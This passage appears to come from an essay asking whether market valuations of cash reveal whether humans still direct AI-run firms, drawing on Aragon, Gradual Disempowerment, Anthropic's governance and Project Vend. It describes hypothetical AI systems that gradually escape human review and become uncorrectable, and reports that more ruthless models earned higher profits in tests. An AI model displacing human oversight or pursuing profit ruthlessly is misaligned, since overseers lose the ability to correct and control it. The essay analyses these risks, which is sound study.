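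The comparison with an AI-run firm is limited because people made the important decisions at Aragon. Tokens also often give their holders no legal claim to the treasury, so a low price may reflect weak rights more than expected waste. Many organisations count their own tokens in their treasuries, which can create a false discount. Suppose a treasury holds $40 million in dollars and $60 million in its own tokens, and the tokens held by outsiders are worth $50 million. Investors seem to value the treasury at half its worth, but they are paying more than the $40 million it could spend without selling its own tokens.

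Aragon's treasury was also large relative to the rest of its business, so the gap was easy to see. Anthropic's $237 billion would be only about 12% of its opening market value.

### Cash at full value under a system nobody directs

Even if every condition held, the price would measure only what the cash was worth to shareholders. Suppose a freight company's AI system turns every retained dollar into equipment and software worth $1.10. At first, managers review the system's plans. Later they approve the plans after reading only summaries, and after ten years no employee understands the business well enough to run it without the system. No one can change the system's goals without stopping the deliveries that keep the company in business. Throughout this time, investors value each dollar of the company's cash at a dollar or more, because the system keeps making them money.

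Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen across a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI systems replace people in these roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. People can lose their influence without any AI system rebelling if companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

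Share prices could encourage this process. If human review slows firms down and some drop it, investors will expect the firms that keep it to earn less. Thezvi reads Anthropic as warning of this kind of pressure, in that it would lose to rivals if it lacked AI that improves AI. There is a hint of the same pressure in the small trials. Petersson is pleased that Luna treats employees kindly, but etailment reports that more ruthless models made higher profits in his company's tests. Investors would value cash more highly in the hands of the ruthless models, at least until their behaviour caused lawsuits or drove away workers.

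Shareholders have some reason to care about control, because their shares are worth less today if an AI system might one day stop paying them. But the effect would be small if the danger were distant. Suppose a firm pays the same dividend every year, investors require an 8% return, and there is a 10% chance that payouts will end after 20 years. Payouts after that date make up about 21% of the firm's value, so the risk lowers the share price by about 2%. A retained dollar that the firm will pay out within five years would lose no value.

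The worst outcomes might not affect the share price even if investors thought them likely, because a shareholder gains nothing from correctly predicting a disaster that leaves no one able to collect. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. Investors can therefore ignore that possibility when choosing between them.

A discount can also appear because people are directing the firm as intended. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The company warns that it may delay or give up opportunities for that mission, even if this costs shareholders money in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. On the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take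 as long as necessary to ensure that its systems would remain under human control.

If Anthropic spent $10 billion on safety tests that earned shareholders nothing, investors who had expected this would have valued that cash at close to zero. A study of cash holdings would count the spending as an agency cost, even though the people in charge had chosen it to keep control of their systems. If they later dropped the tests and spent the money on training a more profitable model, the measured value of cash would rise. The discount would then shrink, which would wrongly reassure an owner who cared about human control but watched only the discount.

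The owners may also change. A pension fund holds shares for people who will retire on the proceeds, so a dollar that reaches the fund still benefits people. If AI-run firms owned large stakes in one another, a dollar could pass from firm to firm and be worth a full dollar to each shareholder without any person deciding how to use it. People might still legally be the final owners, but they would benefit only if some firm eventually paid them.

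To find out whether people direct a firm, owners would have to examine its controls. They could ask who can stop a payment or replace the model, and whether anyone has recently refused one of the model's proposals. In Project Vend, Claudius had no direct access to payments, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Removing that check would have saved labour. If Claudius had then spent the money well, the shop would have been worth more to its owners, and they could not have told from the value of its cash that a human safeguard was gone.
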